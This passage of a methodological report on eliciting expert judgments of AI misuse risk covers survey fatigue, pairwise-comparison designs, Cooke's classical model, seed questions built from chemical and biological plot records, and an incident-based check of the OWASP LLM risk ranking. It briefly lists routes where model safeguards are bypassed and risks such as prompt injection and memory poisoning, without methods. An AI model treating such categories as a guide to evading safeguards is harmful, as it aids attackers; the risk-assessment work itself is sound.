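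Murray and colleagues tried to limit fatigue by letting experts work in their own time over a longer period and by asking about only five levels of capability, although the benchmarks contain far more tasks. Even so, one scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

They also skipped any step that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time without AI. Skipping one such step causes little error, because raising 85% to 100% multiplies the chance of success by only 1.18. But if three skipped steps each have a baseline of 85%, AI could raise their combined chance of success by a factor of 1.63, and the model's estimate would not change.

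Experts would have to answer more questions if their estimates were linked to more evidence. Murray and colleagues tied each factor to one benchmark, and they note that using several would require estimates for every combination of scores. Two benchmarks with five levels each would give 25 combinations per factor, increasing the 400 numbers to 2,000.

### Tired, bored or out of their depth?

Fatigue is only one possible reason for an expert to answer badly late in an interview. Someone who knows nothing about chemical attacks will answer badly from the start, and a break won't help. A bored expert could still answer well but has stopped trying. *SurveyMan* (2014), which describes a tool for finding faults in surveys, also lists questions that are ambiguous, too intrusive or missing a suitable answer. The SaferAI expert who gave the same answer for every level of difficulty may have been bored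 or believed the difference between the levels didn't matter.

To isolate the effect of fatigue, researchers have to vary the order, so that the same question comes early for some people and late for others. *Beyond Literacy* (2026) describes a chart-reading study with this design. Each of 1,083 people answered 32 questions in blocks of four, one block per chart, with the blocks in random order. The researchers could use a block's position as a stand-in for fatigue. However, they left out everyone who gave up, ran out of time or finished the roughly hour-long survey in under 15 minutes. This improves the data but also removes the people most likely to have been tired or bored.

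Two other studies found little decline. *The Quantitative Reasoning for College Science (QuaRCS) Assessment, 1* (2015) reports on a mathematics test that half of a large lecture class took in reverse order. The researchers compared scores on two blocks of 11 questions and concluded that fatigue was not a major factor among students who made an effort. But a large proportion of students quit midway.

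*Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (2019) analyses a Facebook survey that presented its questions in random order. Answers to some questions depended on how late in the survey the question appeared, and in about 10% of possible pairs, one question affected the answer to the next. The researchers judged these effects to be small. They used only completed surveys, about 30% of the total, so the result is weak evidence about people who stopped partway.

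*Meeting effectiveness and inclusiveness* (2023), a study of remote meetings, found more worrying signs in a two-question survey that people received repeatedly. Over time, fewer of them responded, and those who did gave more ratings of four or five stars. The researchers suspected fatigue, although dissatisfied people may have stopped replying. Removing answers that took less than four seconds lowered the share of people who gave top marks on both questions by 14 percentage points, so many of the top marks were probably careless. This suggests boredom more than exhaustion, since answering two questions takes little effort.

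These results only partly apply to expert panels. People who agree to spend weeks on a study of AI misuse are probably more like the students who made an effort than the ones who quit. But estimating how AI would change the number of criminal groups, and explaining the estimate in writing, is much harder than rating a meeting. *Beyond Literacy* also excluded people with a PhD, who make up a good part of many expert panels. *Dynamic Question Ordering in Online Surveys* (2016) cites evidence that even paid participants "satisfice", meaning they give an answer that is good enough to move on.

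The nuclear power test is closer to comparing AI misuse scenarios, because its instructors were experts comparing the likelihood of rare events. They made 295 choices each and rarely contradicted themselves. But that result is an average over all the choices, so their consistency may still have declined towards the end. Choosing the more likely of two events is also easier than estimating how many times more likely it is. Experts also drop out or skip questions, as some did in the reef study and in SaferAI's workshop.

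Murray and colleagues report no comparison of experts' early and late answers, so the effect of fatigue on their 400 numbers is unknown. Any fixed limit, such as "no more than 30 comparisons per expert", would be a guess. A panel can measure its own limit if the interviewer randomizes the order of questions for each expert and checks whether later answers conflict more with the rest.

### Fourteen comparisons instead of thirty-six

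The surest way to reduce the burden is to ask fewer questions, and some sets of pairs are much more informative than others. Bozóki and colleagues looked for sets in which each item appears in about the same number of comparisons and a short chain of comparisons connects any two items. They prefer short chains because errors accumulate along long ones. They cite a table tennis ranking that seemed misleading, in which only a long series of matches connected two of the players.

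For nine items, they found a pattern of 14 comparisons in which any two items are at most two comparisons apart. The table shows this pattern for nine misuse routes.

| Route | Type of harm | Access to the model | Compare with routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cyber | Hosted, safeguards working | 2, 4, 5 |
| 2 | Cyber | Hosted, safeguards bypassed | 1, 3, 6 |
| 3 | Cyber | Open | 2, 4, 7, 8 |
| 4 | Biological | Hosted, safeguards working | 1, 3, 9 |
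| 5 | Biological | Hosted, safeguards bypassed | 1, 7, 8 |
| 6 | Biological | Open | 2, 8, 9 |
| 7 | Chemical | Hosted, safeguards working | 3, 5, 9 |
| 8 | Chemical | Hosted, safeguards bypassed | 3, 5, 6 |
| 9 | Chemical | Open | 4, 6, 7 |

Each comparison appears twice in the table, once for each route, so the expert gives 14 ratios. Eight would be enough to link the nine routes, and the other six provide checks. For example, the expert never compares routes 1 and 3 directly, but two paths connect them. Suppose the expert says that route 3 is 4 times as likely as route 2, and route 2 is twice as likely as route 1. Route 3 should then be 8 times as likely as route 1. If the expert also says that route 3 is 30 times as likely as route 4, and route 1 is 5 times as likely as route 4, the second path gives a ratio of 6. The gap between 8 and 6 is small enough to accept.

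The analyst then finds the nine weights whose ratios come closest to the 14 answers on a logarithmic scale. The next table shows how accurate the resulting ratios would be if each answer were typically wrong by a factor of 2 and the errors were independent.

| Design for nine routes | Answers | Typical error of a calculated ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, each route with the next | 8 | Factor of 2 to 7.1 |
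| One route against all the others | 8 | Factor of 2 to 2.7 |
| Most and least likely against all the others | 15 | Factor of 1.4 to 2 |
| The 14 comparisons above | 14 | Factor of 1.7 to 1.9 |
| Every pair | 36 | Factor of 1.4 |

The pattern with 14 comparisons is about equally accurate for every pair of routes. Rezaei's method is most accurate for the ratio between the most and least likely routes and least accurate for ratios among the routes in between. The 14-comparison pattern is therefore the better choice for a developer who expects routes to be nearly tied for second most likely.

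Asking about all 36 pairs is still more accurate, unless the extra questions make the answers much worse. The full set would be no better on average than the 14 only if its answers were typically wrong by a factor of about 3.4 instead of 2, which would take severe fatigue. But this calculation covers only independent errors. If an expert wrongly believes that open models are useless to attackers, that belief will distort every comparison with routes 3, 6 and 9, and asking 22 more questions won't correct it.

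Longer lists allow greater time savings. Bozóki and colleagues note that 24 items can be arranged so that each appears in five comparisons and any two are either compared directly or linked through one other item. At two minutes each, these 60 comparisons would take two hours, while comparing every pair would take about nine. They also warn against patterns that divide the items into two groups and only compare items from different groups. For example, an expert asked only to compare cyber routes with biological ones would never directly compare two cyber routes.

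### Choosing, sharing and spacing the questions

An interviewer can also use earlier answers to choose the next pair. After the 14 comparisons, the interviewer could ask only about pairs whose order is still unclear or whose paths conflict. The ranking method in the first table works similarly, so it needs at most 21 choices for nine routes instead of 36. However, one early mistake can put a route in the wrong half of the list, and the expert won't see the comparisons that would reveal it.

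Adaptive questioning also makes experts' answers harder to compare, because experts answer different questions in different orders. *Dynamic Question Ordering in Online Surveys* describes another risk, using a survey that shows people a running estimate of their energy use. Someone who doesn't want the estimate to rise may understate the temperature they prefer at home. Similarly, an expert who can see the ranking change might adjust an answer to keep a favoured route on top, so the interviewer should hide the results until the expert has finished.

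Dividing the pairs among experts reduces each expert's work without leaving any pair out. If nine experts each compare 12 of the 36 pairs, the panel gives three answers for every pair, and each expert needs 24 minutes instead of 72. Ratios suit this arrangement better than absolute estimates because an expert who overrates every kind of attack can still give a correct ratio.

However, the analyst then has fewer answers for checking any one expert's consistency, and experts may lose useful context. Murray and colleagues had the same experts estimate every factor in a scenario, because estimating one factor often helps with the next.

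Putting the questions in random order spreads the effect of fatigue evenly over them but doesn't reduce it. *The Quantitative Reasoning for College Science (QuaRCS) Assessment, 1* makes the same point about unmotivated students. Spreading the effect still matters when comparing routes, because if every interview ended with the chemical routes, a decline in the quality of answers would look like uncertainty about chemical attacks. But random order also makes experts jump between subjects, so randomizing blocks of related questions, as in the study of charts, is a reasonable compromise.

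Repeating a few pairs at the end of the interview measures how consistent the answers are and takes about two minutes per pair. The interviewer should reverse the wording, so that an expert who first compared A with B now compares B with A. A single difference is weak evidence of fatigue, because if each answer contains a random error of a factor of 2, two answers to the same question will typically differ by a factor of 2.7 even when the expert isn't tired. The analyst needs repeats from many experts, including some early in the interview, to distinguish fatigue from ordinary inconsistency.

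Breaks are the simplest remedy, and *Meeting effectiveness and inclusiveness* recommends a pause between requests. Their main drawback for a panel is that they lengthen the study. If it takes months, more experts may drop out, and the AI models they were asked about may be out of date before it ends.

### Narrow questions or broad ones?

SaferAI needs so many estimates mainly because it splits each scenario into small steps. An interviewer could instead describe an AI model in full and ask how much damage attackers would do with it each year, which would take one estimate per capability level instead of ten.

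SaferAI's researchers say their experts found narrow questions easier to reason about, and panels agreed on them more easily. Murray and colleagues add that an expert answering a broad question has to weigh many things at once, and that narrow answers show which step drives the risk and where a safeguard would help most. A developer who knows only the total risk can't tell whether to make attacks less likely to succeed or to discourage people from attempting them.

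Critics of the approach reply that easier agreement may be a bad sign. If experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the analyst's formula hides that disagreement. The formula can also omit things an expert would consider when estimating the total. For instance, more criminals may attempt an attack once it becomes profitable. If AI doubles the chance of success and this also doubles the number of attackers, successful attacks become four times as frequent. A model that counts only the higher chance of success would miss two thirds of that increase. Defenders may also improve their security as losses rise, which would lower the total.

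SaferAI's researchers accept that such links exist. They could add the links to the model, but experts would then have to answer even more questions to estimate how strong each link is. The researchers also doubt that a single broad question would solve the problem, since experts often interpret even narrow steps differently and might picture different attacks when judging a total.

The answer depends on how errors combine, so arithmetic alone doesn't settle the dispute. Suppose an expert's direct estimate of the total would typically be wrong by a factor of 10. If the expert instead estimates ten components and multiplies them, and the errors are independent, the product is more accurate as long as each estimate is typically wrong by less than a factor of 2.1. If all ten errors point in the same direction, perhaps because the expert overrates AI in general, each estimate has to be within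 a factor of 1.26 for the product to be more accurate. That is a real danger here, since the expert bases all ten estimates on the same imagined AI model.

SaferAI's researchers support narrow questions by citing three studies from 1988 to 1996, which an elicitation textbook presents as evidence that breaking a question down improves judgments. They concede that the studies are old and may not apply to models like theirs, and say that a direct comparison of the two approaches would be worthwhile. The comparison would need events with known outcomes, because the two approaches could give the same answer and both be wrong.

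Murray and colleagues keep a step whole if choosing how to split it would introduce more error than leaving the expert to consider all the possibilities together. This is typically the case when there are records of how often the step succeeds but not of how it succeeds. They also acknowledge that keeping steps whole causes a problem in their cyber models. Attackers may use the same kind of step several times in one attack, and an expert has to combine all those uses in a single probability, which is hard to do well.

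To compare routes, an interviewer can start with broad ratios and add detail only where it could change a decision. Comparing nine routes takes 14 ratios. With the four-step question and two rounds, the expert gives 112 numbers, little more than a quarter of what SaferAI needed for one scenario. If two routes come out close together or the experts disagree about them, the interviewer can split that ratio into smaller ones. An expert who says that scenario A is 10 times as likely as B might explain that five times as many groups would attempt A, that each would try equally often, and that an attempt is twice as likely to succeed. If the three smaller ratios multiply to 40 instead of 10, the expert can reconsider the overall ratio and the smaller ones before the interview ends.

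## How can the calibration of comparative judgments be tested?

Repeated questions and cross-checked ratios show whether an expert's answers are consistent, but not whether they are right. To test accuracy, an analyst has to compare the answers with known facts. *Calibration* is how closely the confidence an expert expresses, through probabilities or ranges, matches how often the expert is right.

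### When is a ratio right?

An expert's probabilities are well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Their 80% ranges are well calibrated if they contain the true value about 80% of the time. The analyst needs many answers to test either one, because whether a single unlikely event happens is weak evidence of calibration.

Ratios are harder to test because nobody can observe how many times more likely A is than B. If there are records of many past cases of both kinds, the analyst can calculate the true ratio and compare it with the expert's answer on a logarithmic scale. A calibrated expert's errors should average out to zero for large ratios as well as small ones. For future events, the analyst can convert the ratio into a probability. If A is r times as likely as B, and both are rare and independent, the chance that A happens before B is

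r / (r + 1)

An expert who answers "ten times" is therefore giving A a 10/11, or 91%, chance of coming first. If experts are well calibrated, the event they judged likelier should come first in about 91% of cases over many pairs rated ten to one.

Checking for consistency can't replace such tests. If one expert squared every true ratio in the running example and another took its square root, each expert's judgments would be internally consistent but miscalibrated.

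| Ratio | True value | Logarithm doubled | Logarithm halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.6 |
| C to B | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| A to B | 10 | 100 | 3.2 |

The first two numbers in each column multiply to the third, apart from rounding, so both experts would pass any consistency test. But a developer who relied on the expert with the doubled logarithms would set the wrong priority. An attack of type B kills 50 times as many people as one of type A. Type A is actually 10 times as likely as type B, so B has five times the expected deaths of A. With that expert's ratio of 100, A appears to have twice the expected deaths of B.

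A few questions with known answers would reveal whether an expert exaggerates ratios, for example by squaring them, which doubles their logarithms. Suppose the analyst asks for ten ratios, most of them around 10 or 1/10, and the expert's answers also contain random errors of about a factor of 3. The analyst could then estimate the number by which the expert multiplies the logarithms to within about 0.15, which is easily enough to distinguish 2 from 1. The true ratios have to be far from 1, because the random errors would hide the difference between 1.2 and its square, 1.44.

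### Cooke's classical model

The best-known system for testing experts this way is the *classical model*, which Roger Cooke set out in 1991. The analyst mixes the real questions with *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. The analyst can also use questions whose answers will become known later. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* calls these ideal, since no expert can have looked up the answers.

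For each question, an expert gives three numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively. These divide the possible answers into four bins with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. With 20 seed questions, a calibrated expert would expect 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values to land in the four bins.

Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula for measuring how far an expert's results are from these proportions. If N is the number of seed questions, p is a bin's stated probability and s is the share of true values that landed in it, then

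T = 2N × the sum over the four bins of s × ln(s/p)

T is zero for a perfect match. The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. The analyst looks it up in a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom. The results below are invented.

| | Lowest bin | Second bin | Third bin | Highest bin | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
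| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
| Cautious expert | 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Overconfident expert | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |

An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke added an *information score*. For each seed question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains the true value and every expert's numbers, and extends it by 10% at both ends. If a bin has probability p and takes up a fraction r of this interval, the score for the question is the sum of p × ln(p/r) over the four bins. On an interval from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. For ratios, the analyst should measure the interval on a logarithmic scale.

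An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the average information score. Suppose the overconfident expert has an information score of 2.0 and the cautious one has 1.0. The products are about 0.012 and 0.83, so the cautious expert gets nearly 99% of the weight. Cooke intended this imbalance so that experts could not make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges. The combined answer is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined answer the best score on the seed questions.

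### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

The largest application so far resembles the comparison of misuse routes. The World Health Organization asked 72 experts what share of the cases of various diseases comes through food, water, air and other pathways. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) describes the results from 112 distinct panels, each with 10 to 15 seed questions. In one seed question, experts estimated the average blood lead level that a United Nations report gave for Nigerian children.

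Only 4 of the 72 experts (6%) had a calibration score above 0.05, compared with 29% of experts in other studies. Experts who gave narrower ranges also tended to be less accurate, so giving more weight to confident experts would have made the results worse. Averaging all the experts' distributions with equal weights raised accuracy to an acceptable level, but the combined ranges were much wider than the individual experts'. Weighting experts by performance raised the average information score from 0.52 to 1.14 but slightly reduced accuracy.

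Performance weights beat equal weights on the product of the two scores in 69% of the panels, compared with 97% of 33 earlier studies. Aspinall and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the compromises the project required. Its experts were new to the method and answered remotely, which would probably also be true of experts on a misuse panel.

Both percentages are *in-sample*, meaning the analysts tested the weights on the same seed questions they used to set them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this objection to an earlier comparison of 45 studies. It adds that the measure of success, calibration times information, is what Cooke's method is designed to maximize.

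An *out-of-sample* test meets the first objection. The analyst sets the weights using some of the seed questions and tests them on the rest. Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke did this in 2017 for 33 studies, using 80% of the seed questions to set the weights. Performance weights scored higher overall than equal weights in 26 studies (79%), which would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. They scored higher because their information score was about twice that of equal weights, even though their calibration score was only about three quarters as high.

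The better choice of weights therefore depends on what the user needs. A regulator who wants ranges that are likely to contain the truth has reason to prefer equal weights. A developer who can't act on a ratio "somewhere between 0.1 and 1,000" may accept slightly less reliable ranges if they are much narrower. The choice also depends on who is on the panel. In tests on panels of language models, *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found equal averaging competitive when every member was strong, but fragile when some were unreliable.

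### Too few questions, or the wrong ones

Ten or twenty seed questions are enough to reveal gross overconfidence but not to rank good experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's warning that ten questions are too few to determine whether an expert is calibrated. They calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

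The score makes this problem worse because it measures how strong the evidence is that an expert is miscalibrated, rather than how miscalibrated they are. If two experts are both perfectly calibrated, their scores are essentially random numbers between 0 and 1. Half the time, one of them will score more than twice as high as the other by chance, and will get more than twice the weight if their information scores are equal.

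Critics also say that the calibration score is not a *proper scoring rule*, under which experts do best by stating what they really believe. For example, an expert whose wide ranges contain all 20 true values, with ten above the expert's middle estimates and ten below, has a calibration score of 0.24. The expert could raise it to 1 by deliberately giving one range that is too low to contain the true value and one that is too high. Aspinall and colleagues reply that, over the long run, experts maximize their expected combined score only by giving their true opinions, but a long-run result gives little assurance with a set of 20 questions.

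Calleo examines the less familiar problem of seed questions that share a cause. The standard table assumes that the questions are independent, but analysts often choose several that are not. If ten questions concern losses from different types of cybercrime in the same year, and cybercrime unexpectedly surges, even a calibrated expert may miss most of them. In Calleo's simulations, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts failed a test based on the usual score, when only 5% should have. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions appeared to carry only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

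Calleo's simplest correction divides T by the ratio of the actual to the effective number of questions. If the overconfident expert's 20 questions were equivalent to only 12.5 independent ones, T would fall from 12.5 to 7.8 and the calibration score would rise from 0.006 to 0.05. The expert would still look overconfident, but the expert's weight would depend heavily on a correction that the analyst can only estimate.

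For a misuse panel, seed questions are probably best used to find large, repeated errors and tell the experts about them. They may also help an analyst choose among experts who disagree as widely as those SaferAI consulted. Any report that uses performance weights should also publish the equally weighted answer.

### A ratio question with a known answer

Seed questions for the classical model are usually about single quantities, but an analyst can also build them from ratios. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) provide suitable data in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They studied whether a model developed at Amazon helped non-experts plan attacks, and compared reviewers' estimates of the plans' chances with a database of past plots by non-state actors.

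| Type of plot | Plots with apparent intent to release an agent | Led to use of an agent | Share | 100 or more casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 | 55% | 11 |
| Biological | 89 | 23 | 26% | 0 |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 | 7% | 0 |

An interviewer could ask, "How many times as likely was a chemical plot as a biological plot to lead to use?" The right answer is 55% ÷ 26%, or 2.1, but small changes in the question's wording would change it.

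| Question about the recorded plots | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many times as likely was a chemical plot as a biological plot to lead to use? | 2.1 |
| How many times as many chemical plots as biological plots led to use? | 9.3 |
| How many times as many chemical plots as biological plots were there? | 4.3 |
| How many times as high were the odds of use for a chemical plot? | 3.5 |
| How many times as likely was a biological plot as a chemical plot to stop short of use? | 1.7 |

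The answer of 9.3 is the product of two ratios, because there were 4.3 times as many chemical plots and each was 2.1 times as likely to lead to use. An expert who knows the database perfectly but misreads the question could therefore be wrong by a factor of more than four. The analyst would then record the expert as badly calibrated, although the wording was at fault.

The figure 9.3 corresponds to likelihood in the sense of how often a scenario occurs, and 2.1 corresponds to the chance that an attempt succeeds. Seed questions should match the real ones, so a panel comparing how often attacks will happen should practise on counts, and one comparing attackers' chances of success should practise on shares.

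Comparing the share of each type of plot that led to use gives three ratios: 2.1 for chemical to biological, 3.6 for biological to radiological, and 7.7 for chemical to radiological. An expert who squared every ratio would answer 4.6, 13 and 60. Only two of the ratios are independent, because the first two determine the third. An analyst would need other comparisons, perhaps by decade or region, to reach ten independent questions. New comparisons would also be better because experts may have read these figures in the paper.

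The question should also name the database and its inclusion rules. Gupta and colleagues exclude vague "protoplots" with too little evidence of intent, and cases in which people held an agent only to make threats. Counting these would lower the shares of cases that led to use. The database also omits plots that nobody discovered, and an abandoned plan is easier to miss than an attack. A seed question about the database has an exact answer, but an expert who thinks about all plots, recorded or not, could reasonably give a different one.

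The last column of the plot data can't supply a ratio, because 11 divided by zero is undefined. It also doesn't show that biological plots are less likely to cause 100 casualties. If their true chance were the same as for chemical plots (11 in 387, or 2.8%), a set of 89 biological plots would still have about an 8% chance of including no such case. Gupta and colleagues use 4% as an upper bound for biological plots, based on four cases with 10 or more casualties, and 3% for chemical plots. Comparing these two figures would make biological plots look more likely to cause 100 casualties, although all the recorded plots that did so were chemical.

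### Does skill on past cases carry over?

The value of such seed questions for AI misuse depends on how closely future attackers resemble past ones. A 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, a terrorism journal published at West Point, argues that many predicted uses of new technology by terrorists remain hypothetical. Terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. If that continues, someone who understands past plots has an advantage in comparing future ones.

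Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* accepts that terrorists produced only crude weapons in the past, despite years of alarm, but argues that AI and synthetic biology will probably let them create pathogens in ways that earlier militants could not. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". Seed questions about recorded plots would not reveal this habit, because an expert who has it could still score well on them.

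Seed questions about past plots test both an expert's knowledge and their habits of judgment. Knowing that few biological plots led to the use of a weapon may become less helpful if AI makes such weapons easier to produce. But a habit of giving ranges that are too narrow, or of exaggerating how much likelier one scenario is than another, probably carries over to new subjects. If so, a bad score on these questions is a stronger reason to doubt an expert's judgments about AI misuse than a good score is to trust them.

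Analysts could partly test whether the weights carry over to different kinds of plots. They could set the weights using questions about plots before 2000 and check them on later plots, or set them using chemical plots and check them on biological ones. If the weights no longer helped on the second set, analysts would have little reason to expect them to help with attacks assisted by future AI models, which differ even more from past plots.

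### What incident records can check now

Cybercrime provides the most outcomes for testing comparative judgments. Anterola and colleagues note that the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024. An interviewer could ask experts to predict the ratio between next year's reported losses from two types of fraud, then score the answers when the FBI publishes its figures.

These records still don't give true ratios. Reported losses are only a small part of the worldwide total, partly because the FBI hears mainly from Americans. The missing cases would cancel out of a ratio only if victims reported every type of crime equally often, and a company that paid an extortionist may be more reluctant to report it than a person who lost their savings. Victims often can't know whether the attacker used an AI model, so the records are much more useful for checking experts' judgments about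 cybercrime in general than about uplift.

There are almost no outcomes against which to check judgments about biological attacks that kill many people. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), said there had been no major AI-enabled biological or chemical incident so far. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, who described using AI to improve their operations. It concludes that such cases have not yet amounted to a mass-casualty attack.

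Waiting for an attack won't settle the comparison between A and B in the running example, because the first attack of either type would take 91 years on average. Even if that attack were of type A, it would hardly help to choose between experts who said A was ten times as likely as B and those who said three times, since they gave A a 91% and a 75% chance of coming first, respectively.

### An expert ranking against 6,639 incidents

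OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks the ten most important security risks of applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares the expert vote behind the 2026 list with incident records. In that vote, about 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks by importance. Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 records from three databases of software vulnerabilities and one of harms involving AI. Three language models sorted the records into the 20 risk categories, which produced 6,639 usable labels.

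The models often put records in the wrong category. The share of records assigned to a category that belonged there ranged from 13% to 93% across categories. Lambros and Wilson therefore used a statistical model to correct each category's count before ranking the risks.

The two rankings agreed only weakly, scoring 0.20 (90% interval −0.16 to 0.57) on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Leaks of sensitive information ranked near the top of both lists, and three narrower risks ranked near the bottom of both. The table shows the five largest disagreements.

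| Risk | Rank by experts | Rank by incidents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (hostile instructions that override a model's own) | 1 | 12 (4–18) |
| Poisoning of a model's stored memory | 4 | 16 (6–20) |
| Attacks through the tools a model is connected to | 7 | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 (1–5) |
| Deliberate use of AI as a weapon | 17 | 8 (3–15) |

This is not evidence that the experts were badly calibrated, because they were scoring importance, which includes how much damage a risk could do, not predicting counts in a database. An expert could rank prompt injection first and still correctly expect few reports of it.

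Differences in reporting could explain much of the rest. Lambros and Wilson suggest that developers actively defend against prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks become public, and that attacks on memory and tools are too new to have left much of a record. Misinformation gets plenty of news coverage. If a database captured half of all cases of one risk and 1 in 50 cases of another, the ratio of its counts would be wrong by a factor of 25, which is enough to reverse a ranking.

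The "weapon" category is the closest to misuse, but most of its 863 records describe disinformation, fake media and similar abuse, not the catastrophic attacks that a misuse panel would compare. The boundaries between categories were also unclear, since a fake political video could belong in this category or under misinformation.

The incident ranking is also uncertain. One person checked the 1,200 records used as the answer key and overruled the models' majority on 553 of them. The work has not been peer reviewed, and Lambros and Wilson help run the project whose list they were testing. They call the expert ranking robust because the result held up when four language models each re-sorted a set of test records. But three of those models had also done the original sorting, so the test is only weak evidence that the incident ranking doesn't depend on the choice of model, and it can't show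 that the experts were right.

A fairer test would be to ask practitioners in advance: "Next year, how many reports about misinformation will this database receive for each report about prompt injection?" They would then be predicting the same quantity that the analyst later measures, including any bias in what people report.

### Scoring steps on the way

Without waiting for a catastrophe, an analyst can score an expert's forecasts of *intermediate events*, smaller or earlier events that the expert's reasoning implies. If an expert thinks A is ten times as likely as B mainly because more groups would attempt it, arrests and prosecutions can provide some evidence about attempts. The analyst might ask whether the next conviction for an attack planned with AI will involve a cyberattack or a biological one. An expert who answers "four to one for cyber" has given cyber an 80% chance.

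A common measure for such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If 80% is the correct probability, an expert who says 80% will average 0.16 over many such questions. An expert who doubles the logarithm of the correct ratio, four to one, will say sixteen to one, or 94%, and average 0.18. These averages are so close that it would take about 26 independent questions of this kind before the results typically favoured 80% over 94% by 20 to 1.

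Some forecasts about AI misuse already have dates. In the interview, Casper said that open models trail the most advanced closed ones by about six months. He expected an open model to match the cyber abilities of two leading closed models, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, by around Christmas 2026. The forecast is relevant to comparing open and hosted models, and an analyst could score it if Casper gave a probability and named the tests that would decide it.

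The choice of test can determine whether a forecast counts as correct. A forum post, *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, predicted that by late 2025 AI would be able to help novices acquire and use biological weapons. The studies that Gupta and colleagues list have mixed results on whether AI helps novices with biology. In one, novices who used AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those who didn't. In another, a laboratory trial with 153 novices, AI made no significant difference to the main outcome. A forecaster could cite either study to claim success unless someone had fixed the criterion beforehand.

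The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Casper and three co-authors, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. The paper uses the same casualty and damage thresholds for a major attack as California's law. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the first major attack would probably involve either an open model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

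Predictions about the first attack are close to split fractions, because they assume that the attack has happened and concern the path it took. An analyst can't score them until it happens. That single attack could then settle all nine predictions, so they would count for much less than nine independent results. For example, if three of them assumed an open model and the attackers used a closed one, all three would be wrong.

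To make the predictions scorable, the forecasters would need to give each one a probability and say how to score it if no attack occurs by a certain date. They would also have to define terms such as "poorly safeguarded" in advance. Otherwise, after a successful attack through a closed model, almost anyone would call its safeguards poor, and the prediction could hardly fail. The State of AI Report used an urgent meeting of NATO or the United Nations as the criterion for its prediction of a severe AI-related security incident. Observers can check that easily, but whether governments call a meeting depends on politics as well as on the incident.

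Good results on intermediate events support only the part of a ratio that they test. Suppose an expert judges A ten times as likely as B because she expects five times as many attempts at A and thinks each attempt is twice as likely to succeed. Arrests may eventually confirm, roughly, the fivefold difference in attempts. But if an attempt at B is actually 20 times as likely to succeed as an attempt at A, then B is four times as likely as A, and the developer could not have learned this from the record of arrests.

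## Can language models answer in place of experts?

Comparing every pair of 24 misuse routes would take a human expert more than nine hours. A language model could do it in well under an hour and repeat the task as often as needed without fatigue. But researchers have mostly asked models for absolute estimates, so the evidence on how well models estimate the ratio between two likelihoods is as indirect as it is for human panels.

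### How a simulated panel works

In *Scalable Delphi*, Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz of the German research centre CISPA run a Delphi study with language models in every role. For each panelist, the analyst writes a *persona*, a short description of an expert's job, background and way of reasoning. Their cybersecurity panel is a single model prompted with five different personas: a company's security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

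Each panelist gets the same question and evidence and returns an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons, without seeing the others' answers. Another copy of the model, acting as mediator, gives the panelists an anonymous summary, and they revise or confirm their estimates. The analyst takes the mean of the final answers, or the median if a few very large values could dominate the mean.

Rerunning SaferAI's study of criminals who extort money from a small company took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with one language model and $76 with another. A three-round study with human experts typically takes three to four months. The analyst can also change one sentence of the evidence and repeat the study with models that have no memory of their first answers, which is impossible with people.

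### Three tests with known answers

Nobody knows the true likelihood of a misuse scenario, so Lorenz and Fritz tested their panels on numbers they could check. They used published scores from three cybersecurity benchmarks, where a score is the share of tasks an AI system completes. They hid one score at a time, showed the panel the rest and asked it to estimate the hidden one. They ran the test with two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and three open ones. The table gives the results for the commercial models.

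| Benchmark | AI systems | Correlation with true scores | Average error (percentage points) | Error from guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
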